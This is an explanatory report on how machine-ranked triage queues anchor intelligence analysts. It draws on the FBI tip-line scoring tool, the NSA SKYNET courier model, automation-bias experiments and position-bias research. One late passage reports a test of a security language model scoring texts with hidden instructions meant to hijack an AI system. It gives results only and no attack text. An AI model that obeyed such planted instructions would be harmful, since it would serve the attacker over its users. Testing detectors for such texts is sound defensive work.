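# Anchoring of Intelligence Analysts on Machine-Ranked Triage Queues

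## Ranked queues in intelligence work and the errors they invite

A machine-ranked queue is a list of items awaiting human review, ordered by a software-assigned score. Intelligence and security agencies use such queues because they receive more reports, intercepts and tips than their staff can read, and the scores give analysts a place to start. But two equally important items can get very different amounts of attention because one is near the top and the other near the bottom. Rank anchoring is the influence of an item's position or score on how closely people examine it and how they judge it, beyond what its content warrants. The problem is worst for novel threats, whose features differ from those of the cases in the model's training data, because the software has little basis for ranking them high.

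Few researchers have directly tested whether machine-ranked queues anchor intelligence analysts' judgments. Much of the evidence comes from people who do roughly comparable work, such as fingerprint examiners and physicians, and it is often unclear how far that evidence applies to analysts.

### The FBI's tip line

Some details of one such queue are public. The FBI's National Threat Operations Center in West Virginia takes calls and electronic tips from the public for the whole bureau. Paul Abbate, then the FBI's deputy director, told a conference in September 2024 that the center averaged about 4,000 calls and emails a day and had just taken more than 7,000 in one day (Grace Dille, MeriTalk). The FBI gave The Washington Times (2024) a slightly higher average of 4,300.

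The Department of Justice's public inventory of AI uses includes a tool for the FBI's tip line called "Complaint Lead Value Probability". According to an undated version of the inventory, the tips that the algorithm scores as highest priority come first in the queue for human review. According to the 2023 version, the software uses the synopsis of a call or the text of an electronic tip to predict the probability that the tip has "lead value", meaning, for example, that it contains a threat to life or leads staff to refer it to a partner agency or open a Guardian (a record in the FBI's threat-tracking system). The model learned from data generated by earlier complaint reviewers, and the FBI put it into use in September 2019. The FBI screens social media posts more strictly than calls because there are so many of them. It forwards only posts that score above a set threshold, so reviewers never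 see the rest through this system.

Cynthia Kaiser, a deputy assistant director in the FBI's Cyber Division, described a different order in June 2024. A person looks at the tip first and flags it one way or another. Language models then go over the synopsis to check "did we miss something", as MeriTalk quoted her. FedScoop's *FBI's AI work includes 'Shark Tank'-style idea exploration, tip line use case* (2024) treated her remarks and the inventory entry as descriptions of the same tool.

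The two accounts differ on when the software scores a tip. This matters because a score assigned before anyone reads the tips determines which tips wait, while a later score can only add to what people have already caught. In October 2024, Jacqueline Maguire, then the bureau's chief AI officer, gave an account compatible with both. According to MeriTalk's *FBI keys on AI enhanced capabilities for law enforcement*, she said that a human assesses every tip, that AI prioritizes the workload, and that AI also helps staff flag tips that were handled differently from similar ones. The software probably sorts tips before staff read them and checks them afterward, but the public statements don't settle this.

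FBI Director Kash Patel described a fuller system in a Fox News op-ed in May 2026. AI tools transcribe each call, draft a summary and compare it with other open threats in the database, and every tip receives a lead value meant to put the most threatening calls first for examiners. He credits the process with stopping a planned mass shooting at a North Carolina preschool. If so, the queue surfaced a real threat, but one success doesn't show how many other threats scored low. He also wrote that AI had "almost zero role" at the FBI when he arrived, which is hard to reconcile with a scoring tool in use since 2019. The Washington Examiner's *Kash Patel says he uses AI everywhere at the FBI* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that with humans alone "we would never sift through them all". Most recently, in WRGA's *FBI overhauls tech backbone to counter AI threats from foreign adversaries* (2026),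 he said the FBI ingests tips immediately and analyzes them before sending leads to field offices. Neither remark makes clear whether a person still reads every tip, as Maguire said in 2024.

The two inventory entries give no threshold, error rate or count of the posts that fell below the line, and they don't specify whether examiners see the score or only the order it produces. When reporters requested the FBI's documents on the tool, the bureau redacted much of the material, including a section on "scores", and declined to answer questions, according to FedScoop's *The FBI is using AI to mine threat tips*. The Department of Justice also withheld some information from the inventory as sensitive to law enforcement, according to its *AI Inventory* page. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that the FBI had 139 approved uses, while its January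 inventory listed 50. It also found that the FBI had not completed the required risk management for any of the nine deployed uses the bureau had listed as high-impact.

### A small queue, worked through

The terms for judging a queue are easiest to explain with a small, invented example. Suppose ten tips arrive, three of them matter, and the staff have time to review four.

| Rank | Score | Does it matter? | Does anyone read it? |
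|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.88 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.81 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.62 | no | yes |
| 5 | 0.44 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.37 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.21 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.15 | yes | no |
| 9 | 0.08 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.03 | no | no |

The score is the number the model gives an item to indicate how likely it is to matter. The review budget is the number of items the staff has time to read, here four. The cut-off is the rank or score below which nobody reads, here between the fourth and fifth tips. The unread pile is everything below the cut-off. The base rate is how common the thing sought is in the whole collection, here three in ten.

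Precision is the share of reviewed items that are relevant, here two of four, or 50%. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the review finds, here two of three, or 67%. Reviewing eight items instead of four would catch the relevant tip at rank 8 and raise recall to 100%, but precision would fall to three of eight, or 37.5%.

The cut-off in a ranked queue can be a score set by rule or the point when analysts run out of time. Under a rule like the FBI's threshold for social media posts, a jump in volume gives analysts more items to read. If time sets the limit, they read the same number of items but stop at a higher score. A team that could read 4,300 tips a day would, on a 7,000-tip day, leave 2,700 for later, including some that would have made the cut the day before.

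Real base rates are far lower than three in ten. Suppose ten of 10,000 items matter, and the software puts eight of them above the cut-off along with 5% of everything else. Recall is a respectable 80%, but analysts have to read about 508 items to find those eight, a precision of 1.6%. The other two are among the 9,492 unread items, a rate of about one in 4,700, which specialists in document review call elusion. Anyone who checked a small sample of the unread items would almost certainly conclude that none of them mattered.

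The analysts in this example can calculate their precision from the items they read that day, but not their recall, because they don't know how many relevant items are among those nobody has opened. The eight they found could be out of ten or out of eighty.

### Anchoring, and the places where rank can cost an item its hearing

The term "anchoring" comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People often estimate a quantity by adjusting from an initial value, and they tend to adjust too little, so different starting values produce different answers. In their best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was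 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65.

Unlike the number on that wheel, a triage score usually carries information, so a sensible analyst should give it some weight. Suppose the wording of a tip is three times as likely to come from a real threat as from a false alarm. An analyst who had good independent grounds for putting the chance of a real threat at 50% before reading the tip should now put it at 75%. An analyst with equally good grounds for starting at 5% should now put it at about 14%. The two can rationally reach different conclusions from the same words.

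A score and an examiner's own judgment often rest on the same evidence. The FBI's model computes its score from the synopsis or the tip's text, so an examiner who starts from the score and then reads that same text as fresh evidence counts it twice. How much weight a score deserves depends on what information the software had that the examiner lacks, and the examiner may have no way of knowing this. To measure anchoring properly, an experimenter has to hold the item constant, vary its rank or score at random, and see whether people's judgments move further than the score's accuracy can justify.

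Anchoring in this strict sense can happen only after someone opens the item, but a low score can cause an item to be missed well before then. The item may never appear on an analyst's screen, like the FBI's sub-threshold social media posts. Or it may appear so far down the list that no one opens it. This is usually called position bias, the tendency to look at and choose items near the top of a list regardless of their relevance, and web search researchers have measured how fast attention drops with rank. Anchoring may occur when an analyst does open the item, sees the low number beside it, and finds the words less alarming than they would have seemed with a high one.

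In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, stresses the difference between an option that a person misweighs and one that never appears. His main example is targeting. In ordinary automation bias, as he uses the term, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. In the triage trap, the system has already filtered out the competing targets, and the commander approves the only one on the screen. He thinks skepticism and better calibration can help someone who weighs visible options badly, but not someone who has no other options to weigh. To address the second problem, he argues, doctrine has to require the system to show alternatives, even if that slows decisions. He expects the same pattern in intelligence analysis.

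Talbert's evidence is thin, and he offers one example as an illustration, not as proof. In a training exercise he took part in, a surveillance system demoted the camera feed that showed a lightly disguised role-player leaving a hotel by a side door. An analyst found the man only by rewinding the footage after another sensor gave a cue. Talbert's logic doesn't depend on this example. It applies directly to a threshold like the one for social media posts, but less cleanly to a long ranked list. A tip at position 3,900 is technically available to anyone who scrolls far enough, though Talbert allows that alternatives may be present "only nominally". Whether such a tip counts as misweighed or filtered out depends mostly on how much time the analyst has.

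### Commission and omission errors

Psychologists define automation bias more broadly than Talbert does. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, who worked on cockpit automation with NASA, defined it as the use of "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring). They split the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a machine's output when it is wrong, as when an examiner escalates a high-scoring tip whose text doesn't support the score. An omission error is failing to notice or act on something because the machine did not flag it, as when an examiner passes over a serious tip that the software scored low.

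Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) ran the founding experiment, which tested whether people with an automated aid miss more than people without one, or whether attention lapses at about the same rate in both groups. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights, which lasted a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to respond to a total of one hundred events by pressing the right button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge went into its red zone.

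Half of the students had a monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and recommended a response. The other half had only the gauges and other instruments. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could be wrong or miss something, but that the instruments were always right. Of the hundred events, the aid gave no prompt on six and an instruction that contradicted the instruments on another six.

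Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) gives these as 41% and 3%. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six false instructions, about 65%, and only one student followed none. This second figure has no comparison group because the other students had no aid to instruct them.

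The students in Skitka's study relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at roughly 81 or 82% when it was 94%. A warning label on a triage score ("this model makes mistakes") may therefore help less than one would hope.

The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. It gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, which outweighed its losses on the twelve where the aid failed. An agency that judged its software by total correct decisions would rightly conclude from numbers like these that it helps. But the losses occur on the events the software gets wrong, so the average is the wrong measure if a novel threat is one of them.

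How far these results apply to intelligence analysts is debatable. The participants were students earning course credit, who had to manage a joystick and had ten seconds to notice a gauge. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, and a tip examiner may have just one. It found complacency in both experts and novices, and found that simple practice did not cure it. The students had an advantage that analysts lack, because their gauges were perfectly reliable and could be checked at a glance, while checking whether a tip is true can take days.

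Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they said afterwards on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. *Automation bias*, a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that some "remembered" confirming cues that had never been there. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but that finding came from an after-the-fact analysis.

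Radiologists may be the closest match to someone reading documents one at a time. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers. This is a commission effect in a task that didn't involve a joystick. The experiment doesn't bear on omission errors, because every image came with a suggestion.

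The two kinds of error also differ in whether they get recorded. When an examiner wrongly escalates a tip, an agent makes calls or knocks on a door, finds nothing and closes the file, which wastes hours but leaves a record. When an examiner wrongly passes over a tip, there is nothing to log. The tip sits among thousands that were rightly passed over, and the agency discovers the error only if the threat later materializes and somebody goes back to look. An agency that learns from its recorded mistakes will therefore see many false alarms and very few misses, and it will be tempted to raise the cut-off.

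One document that FedScoop obtained contains rare written evidence of the second kind of error. In a September 2019 email, an FBI technology specialist pointed to two tips that "would have been closed in the new workflow" and warned colleagues not to expect the algorithm to catch everything. Apparently the specialist could see the problem because people had already reviewed and marked those tips under the old procedure. Once the new workflow is live, that comparison ends unless someone deliberately continues it.

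Training seems to help mostly with commission errors. In a follow-up experiment comparing two-person crews with people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that instruction about automation bias reduced these errors but not omission errors. Crews did no better than individuals on either kind. One plausible reason for the training result is that a commission error begins with a prompt, which gives a trained person a moment to stop and check, while an omission error has no such moment.

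The FBI's second pass over already-judged tips is a sensible response to this because it provides the missing prompt. But what it can catch depends on what the model learned, and Kaiser said the AI learned from the expertise of people who had taken tips for years. Such a model should be good at spotting tips that a tired analyst missed and an experienced colleague would have flagged, but it is much less useful for tips that the experienced colleague would also have passed over.

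### The detection chain

For a threat to come to light through a ranked queue, the item has to land above the cut-off, someone has to open it, and that person has to recognize it for what it is. The probabilities multiply:

P(found) = P(above cut-off) × P(opened, given above) × P(judged rightly, given opened)

Each term after the first is conditional on the one before it, so the formula doesn't require the steps to be independent, but each kind of threat needs its own figures. In an invented example, a familiar threat might have a 0.8 chance of scoring above the cut-off, a 0.9 chance of ranking high enough for someone to open it, and a 0.85 chance of being judged correctly, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.61. A novel threat might have chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.07. The novel threat's overall chance is about a ninth of the familiar one's, even though no single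 step rules it out.

The product also gives an idea of which improvements would help most. If the agency trained its analysts to judge every opened item perfectly, a novel threat's chance of being detected would rise from 0.07 to 0.10. If it instead improved the scoring so that novel threats cleared the cut-off as often as familiar ones, the chance would rise to 0.28. Lowering the cut-off is less effective because analysts open a smaller share of a longer list. If twice as many novel threats cleared the cut-off, at 0.4, but the chance of opening each one fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the overall chance would be 0.084, only slightly higher than before.

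In Kaiser's order, a person reads every tip before any software runs, so the first two terms are both 1 and the novel threat has a 0.7 chance of being judged correctly. Suppose the software then flags a fifth of the threats that people missed, and a second reader judges 0.7 of those correctly, which is generous given that someone has already misjudged them. That adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7, or about 0.04. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first reading, which also needs the most staff. On a day with 7,000 tips, that reading would be hurried, and its accuracy would probably fall below 0.7.

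## Why models trained on known threats score new ones low

The chances of clearing the cut-off, 0.2 for a novel threat and 0.8 for a familiar one, were invented, but the gap has a real cause. Most triage software relies on supervised learning, in which people give the software past cases labelled with the right answers and it works out a rule for telling them apart. That rule gives higher scores to cases that resemble past threats.

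### From labelled cases to a score

Engineers turn each past case into a list of numbers, called features. For a tip, the features might count certain words. For a phone, they might include calls per day and towns visited. Each case also has a label, such as "threat" or "not a threat". A training algorithm then searches for a formula that gives high scores to the threats and low scores to everything else. The software computes the same features for each new item, uses the formula to score it, and sorts the items by score.

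The formulas vary a good deal, but many of them roughly approximate a simple fraction:

score of a new item ≈ past threats that resemble it ÷ all past cases that resemble it

If 200 past tips resemble a new one and 60 of them were threats, the new tip scores about 0.30. If none of the 200 was a threat, it scores about zero, however dangerous it is. If no past tips resemble the new one, the model often gives it a score close to the base rate, which is also near zero because threats are rare. The analyst therefore sees the same low score whether the model learned from many similar tips that were harmless or had none to learn from.

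One simple way to measure resemblance is to average the features of the known threats and compute each new item's distance from that average, called the centroid. Suppose the couriers that an agency already knows about make an average of six trips between cities a week and one phone call a day. The agency scores four more phones (all the numbers are invented):

| Owner of the phone | Trips per week | Calls per day | Distance from the courier average |
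|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter who covers militant groups | 6 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Courier who works like the known ones | 5 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Shopkeeper | 1 | 8 | 8.6 |
| Courier who stays home and receives visitors | 0 | 9 | 10.0 |

The distance is √((trips − 6)² + (calls − 1)²), and the queue ranks phones from the smallest distance to the largest. The reporter comes first because covering militants takes about as much travel as carrying their messages. The courier who stays home comes last, below the shopkeeper. More computing power wouldn't fix this ranking, because the training data includes no couriers who stay home.

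The relevant novelty is in the features the model uses, which can differ from what an expert would consider new. A tip about an unprecedented kind of plot may score high if the caller uses the same alarming words as earlier callers, and a tip about an ordinary plot may score low if the caller describes it oddly. A model that works from text, like the FBI's, could err in either direction.

### Seven couriers among 55 million phones

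*SKYNET*, a US National Security Agency (NSA) slide deck dated June 5, 2012, shows the agency building this kind of model to try to find al-Qaeda couriers from mobile phone records in Pakistan. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides to journalists, and The Intercept reported on them in 2015.

The team had seven known couriers' phones and wanted to find others that "behave similarly". They scanned about 55 million selectors, which are identifiers, such as phone numbers, that an agency uses to collect communications. These were all the selectors the agency had seen in Pakistan that hadn't left Pakistan or Afghanistan. For each one, the team computed 80 features from metadata, which records calls and locations but not what was said. One chart showed that the couriers traveled more than typical Pakistani phone users. The team deliberately didn't trace calls outward from known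 suspects, so a phone could score high without any link to one.

To test a detector, they trained it on six of the couriers, compared the seventh's score with those of random Pakistani selectors, and repeated this with each courier held out in turn. They assumed that none of the random selectors belonged to a target. The miss rate is the share of couriers who score below the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of random selectors that score above it. Since moving the cut-off changes both rates, the team compared false-alarm rates at a fixed miss rate of 50% (equivalent to 50% recall).

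The first detector measured each phone's closeness to the couriers' centroid, as in the table above. Its false-alarm rate was 20% with all the features and 43% with only those for outgoing activity. Random ranking would have given 50%.

A random forest did far better. It is a collection of decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an item's features, such as whether a phone visits more than five towns a week. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data, and the score is typically the share of trees that classify the phone as a courier's. Trees can capture combinations that an average can't, such as couriers traveling a lot and rarely calling anyone. But the forest was trained on six couriers and up to 100,000 random phones, so nearly every path through its trees would have ended among ordinary phones, and an unfamiliar phone would usually end up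 there too.

The random forest's false-alarm rate was 0.18%. To find more training examples, the team then searched the agency's own reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. With those numbers added, the rate fell to 0.008%.

The slides give no estimate of how many couriers there were. If there were 100 among the 55 million phones, each detector would flag 50 of them at a 50% miss rate, along with the following numbers of other people:

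| Detector | False-alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million | Flagged phones per courier found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid, outgoing features | 43% | 23,650,000 | about 473,000 |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | 11,000,000 | about 220,000 |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | about 2,000 |
| Random forest with added numbers | 0.008% | 4,400 | about 90 |

If there were 100 couriers, only about one flagged phone in 90 would belong to a courier, even with the best detector. With 1,000 couriers it would be about one in 10, and with 10 couriers about one in 880. The detector could still be very useful for deciding where to look. Finding one of the 100 couriers by picking phones at random would take about 550,000 checks, so needing only about 90 is roughly a 6,000-fold improvement. But a flag alone is very weak evidence that a particular person is a courier.

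The 0.008% figure is also shaky. The team measured it on about 100,000 test selectors, so it amounts to around eight phones. The mean reciprocal rank got slightly worse when they added the extra numbers, falling from about 1/10 to 1/14. This measure averages one divided by each held-out courier's rank, so higher is better.

As a further check, the team ran the best detector on all 55 million selectors and counted how many of the top 500 the agency had already "tasked", or chosen for surveillance. There were 21, while a random 500 would have contained 0.64 on average. This shows that the scores carried information, but not that the 21 were couriers. The Intercept pointed out that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The check also counts only phones the agency had already tasked, so ranking an unsuspected courier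 first would not have raised the count.

### The couriers a 50% miss rate doesn't cover

The detector could miss close to 100% of couriers who behave differently from the seven, so a 50% miss rate may not hold for couriers in general.

Part of the problem is that the sample has only seven couriers. The 50% miss rate can't be exact, because half of seven falls between three misses and four. With four misses, a standard 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 18% to 90%, and even that assumes the seven are a random sample of all couriers.

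The seven known couriers clearly weren't typical of all couriers, because the NSA had managed to find them. Suppose that 40 of 100 couriers behave like the seven and the other 60 pass messages in some other way. If the detector finds half of the 40 and almost none of the 60, it misses about 80% of couriers overall, but testing it by holding out one known courier at a time would still give a miss rate of 50%. That estimate leaves out couriers who rarely travel or don't carry a phone.

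The extra training data probably made this worse. The team kept only numbers with interesting travel patterns, so the new examples further favored behavior that the model already associated with couriers. That may have improved its detection of one kind of courier without helping it detect other kinds.

### Ahmad Zaidan

The slides name one high scorer, Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The line in *SKYNET* (2015), The Intercept's published copy of the deck, reads, "The highest scoring selector that traveled to Peshawar and Lahore is PROB AHMED ZAIDAN". He therefore came first among the phones that had visited those two cities. His overall rank isn't public, although some later accounts imply that he topped the whole list. "PROB" apparently means that the agency thought the phone was probably his.

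The slide labelled Zaidan a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. The deck offered no evidence for the label. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once and received several of his taped messages, and said contact with such people was a normal part of his job. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, called him "a first class journalist".

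Zaidan's case shows how a model can detect the right behavior and still flag the wrong person. Someone who travels to meet militants looks much like someone who travels on their behalf, and call records alone may not distinguish them. The slide also gave his number on a US terrorism watch list, which suggests, as The Intercept noted, that the government already had a file on him. If so, the model didn't discover him, but an analyst might still read the score and the watch-list entry as two independent reasons for suspicion, when both could have come from the same reporting trips.

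In February 2016, Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup argued in Ars Technica that the NSA's method was unsound and might be getting innocent people killed by drones. The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) repeated their argument that an error rate of 0.18% would mislabel nearly 99,000 of 55 million people. The arithmetic is right, but it shows only how many people the software would wrongly flag at that cut-off, not what happened to them afterwards.

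ZME Science quoted Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, as telling Ars Technica that there were very few known terrorists to learn from. He added that "if they are using the same records" to train and test the model, their assessment of its accuracy was worthless. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* presented this possible flaw as established.

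The condition doesn't seem to hold for the couriers, since the team held each one out before testing on it. It is less clear for the random phones, because the slides list 100,000 random selectors in training and 100,000 in testing without specifying whether these were different phones. If they were the same, the reported false-alarm rate would be much too low, because a random forest can nearly memorize its training examples. Ball's point about the small number of known cases holds either way.

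Martin Robbins of The Guardian questioned whether the NSA had used SKYNET's output for targeting at all, according to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*. Just Security considered it much more likely that human analysts and commanders used such analysis as one of several sources. A second NSA deck on the program, which The Intercept (2015) also published, fits that reading. It lists the courier models among many analytics, alongside handset swapping and visits to airports, and calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritize travel reports. This is some evidence that analysts reviewed the output, but it doesn't show how much a high score swayed them. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used information about the people SKYNET identified.

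Zaidan tried to find out by suing the US government in March 2017, together with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist. Their complaint, in Justia's *ZAIDAN et al v. TRUMP et al* (2017), alleged that SKYNET's false classification of Zaidan had put him on the "Kill List", and that he had fled Pakistan for Qatar after the press reported on the slides. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) explains that "Kill List" is a colloquial name for the list of people the government has approved for targeted killing or capture.

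No court ever ruled on how the NSA used the SKYNET scores. The judge dismissed Zaidan's claims in 2018 because he hadn't plausibly shown that being on a SKYNET list was connected to being on the Kill List. He hadn't alleged that a drone had struck anyone on the SKYNET list. The same court let Kareem's claims, which rested on five near misses from airstrikes in Syria, continue at first, but dismissed them after the government invoked the state secrets privilege, as Ahl reported in *D.C. District Court Dismisses Journalist's Drone Lawsuit*. An appeals court then threw out the case because Kareem hadn't plausibly shown that the United States had fired the missiles or that they were aimed at him (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*).

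### Looking for threats that nobody has labelled

Computer security researchers study this problem because attackers keep inventing new methods. In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson wrote a well-known critique of machine learning for detecting network intrusions. *Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models* (2022) quotes them as saying that the strength of these tools is "finding activity that is similar to something previously seen", which makes the tools poorly suited to finding novel attacks.

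*A False Sense of Security?* (2022) tested three published detectors for industrial control networks. When the researchers removed particular attacks, or whole categories of attack, from the training data, the detectors largely failed to notice them. Training on a single attack or category didn't help the detectors recognize others, apart from some special cases. The researchers concluded that the detectors behaved much more like lists of known attack signatures than their designers had promised.

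The NSA held out one courier and trained the model on six similar ones, which shows whether the model can find another courier of the same sort. A harder test, of whether it can find a new sort, would hold out every courier who works in a particular way, but with only seven couriers, too few would be left to train on.

Open-set recognition is one of two main ways to make software respond to unfamiliar items. An ordinary classifier assigns every item to a category it knows, even if none fits. An open-set classifier also learns known categories, but it can label an item "none of these" when the item lies too far from all of them. *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (2017) applied the idea to types of network attack. In a triage queue, this would separate items that score low because they resemble many earlier harmless ones from items that score low because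 they are unlike anything before. Someone would still have to decide where the unfamiliar items belong in the queue.

Anomaly detection doesn't need examples of threats. The software learns what normal activity looks like and scores each item by how far it departs from that. *Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection* (2020), a survey, notes that security teams often use it for novel attacks because signature matching relies on patterns that someone has already seen. But the survey also counts network congestion and broken file servers as anomalies. Harmless events often cause unusual activity, and an anomaly detector can't distinguish them from threats.

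Searching for unusual phones can produce a very large number of false alarms. Suppose 100 couriers of an unknown kind use phones in Pakistan, and half of them are among the most unusual 1% of the 55 million phones. Analysts would have to check 550,000 phones to find 50 couriers, or 11,000 phones per courier. Assuming the same number of couriers, the best SKYNET detector flagged about 90 phones for each courier it found, but only for couriers like those it was trained on.

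A detector can also miss a new threat because it can identify anomalies only in the features it measures. *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2014) points out that engineers can't list in advance the text strings that will reveal a novel attack, because nobody knows them before the attack becomes public. Its solution is to measure every possible short sequence of bytes in a network message. A byte has 256 possible values, so three-byte sequences alone give 256³, or almost 17 million, features. This avoids guessing what an attack will look like, but gives harmless messages many more ways to look unusual.

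Both approaches would miss the courier who stays home. He makes no trips and nine calls a day, which is almost the same as the shopkeeper's one trip and eight calls. The courier detector ranks him last, and an anomaly detector would probably rank him low too because he looks normal. Finding him would take a different kind of information, such as a record of who visits him. Anomaly detection is seriously limited against threats that try to blend in, and couriers have good reason to try. According to The Intercept, bin Laden warned in 2010 that journalists, especially Zaidan, might be under surveillance without knowing it.

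*Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models* is more optimistic, arguing that methods for detecting unfamiliar items have improved since 2010 and may now help find new attacks. It points out that manufacturers use machine learning to find defects on car assembly lines, where mistakes are also expensive. That comparison seems generous, because cars on an assembly line are meant to be identical, so a difference usually means a defect. People's travel and phone habits vary widely, and most of that variation is innocent.

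An agency can use a threat model to choose most of the items its analysts read and an anomaly score to choose the rest. If a team can read 500 items a day and gives 50 of those places to the items with the highest anomaly scores, it no longer reads the items that the threat model ranked from 451 to 500. If 1% of those are real threats, the team misses one familiar threat every two days on average. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many novel threats the 50 anomalies contain and how much worse it is to miss a novel threat than a familiar one. The team can measure the loss fairly easily, but it may need to read mostly harmless anomalies for months to estimate the gain.

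### Tests on newer models

Larger models learn from far more varied material than SKYNET did, so they might cope better with unfamiliar threats. In *CTO*, an October 2026 paper from the security company Alias Robotics, Mayoral-Vilches tested the company's own cybersecurity language model on a wide range of tasks. One of the model's modes produces a score without writing any text, which makes it fast enough for triage.

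On a queue of security alerts, the scoring mode found only 6.0% of the labelled alert groups, about as many as someone would find by reviewing a random 6% of all groups. When the model wrote out its judgments instead, recall fell to 4.8%, and the company's much larger models reached only 7.8%. These figures don't isolate the effect of novelty, because they combine all the labelled groups. The alerts may also contain too little information for any model to judge them well, which would fit with the larger models doing almost as badly.

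Another of the paper's tests shows the problem with new material more clearly. Mayoral-Vilches gave the scoring mode 165 texts with hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system, along with 70 harmless texts, and used a cut-off of 0.5 set beforehand. A randomly chosen attack scored above a randomly chosen harmless text 99.8% of the time, but only 21 of the 165 attacks (13%) scored above 0.5. A cut-off of 0.2 would have caught 88 of them, still without a false alarm.

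In this test, a team that read down the ranked list until its time ran out could have found nearly all of the attacks, while a team that read only items above the preset score would have missed 87% of them. A rule like the FBI's threshold for social media posts would have the same problem if a new kind of post scored lower overall than the posts used to set the threshold. The ranking may work less well in a real queue, though, because more than two-thirds of the texts in the test were attacks. When threats are rare, even a small share of harmless items with high scores could push the attacks well down the list.

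The paper's best evidence that large models can cope with unfamiliar material comes from a task in which they extracted seven facts from descriptions of software vulnerabilities. Some of the descriptions involved software frameworks that differed from those in the original set. Hand-written text patterns got all seven facts right in 47.2% of cases overall but in only 2.0% of the cases with different frameworks. The company's largest model got about 86% right on the original set and 87% on the different one. So a broadly trained model can apply what it has learned to unfamiliar examples in a way that fixed patterns can't. The novelty was fairly mild, though, as the cases were synthetic and someone had already chosen the seven facts to look for.

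## How attention falls from the top of a list to the bottom

The best measurements of position bias, the tendency to favor items near the top of a list, come from web search, because search engines show ranked lists to huge numbers of people and record what they click.

### Looking and choosing

Search researchers usually split a click into two steps:

P(click at rank k) = P(examined at rank k) × P(judged relevant)

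In the simplest version, the chance that someone examines a result depends only on its rank, and the chance that they judge it relevant depends only on its content and what they searched for. In a triage queue, a click corresponds to opening a tip after seeing its summary line.

Click records alone can't separate how often people look at a result from how often they like it once they look. If 6% of people click the result at rank 5, perhaps 60% look at it and a tenth of those like it, or perhaps 10% look and most of them like it. An agency would have the same problem with its own logs. If analysts rarely open anything below rank 40, the software may be ranking well and leaving little worth opening there, or the analysts may never get that far.

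One solution is to shuffle the results. Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, randomly ordered the top three results for some searches on an e-mail service and the top five for some searches on a file-storage service. The items at each of those ranks were then equally relevant on average, so any difference in clicks between ranks had to come from position.

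They also tried swapping only neighboring results at random. Suppose rank 2 gets 70% as many clicks as rank 1 under such swaps, and rank 3 gets 80% as many as rank 2. People then examine rank 3 about 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% as often as rank 1. The curves from swapping and full shuffling matched closely, which supports the simple formula, at least for the first few ranks.

### Stopping at the first good result

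The formula leaves out what the reader has already seen. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell et al. (2008) altered the rankings of a major search engine and compared several explanations for the resulting clicks. The cascade model, in which people read from the top and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile result, best explained clicks at the early ranks. Neither a steady decay of attention nor a group of people who click rank 1 indiscriminately explained the data well.

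If sᵢ is the chance that the item at rank i satisfies the reader, then:

P(examined at rank k) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ₋₁)

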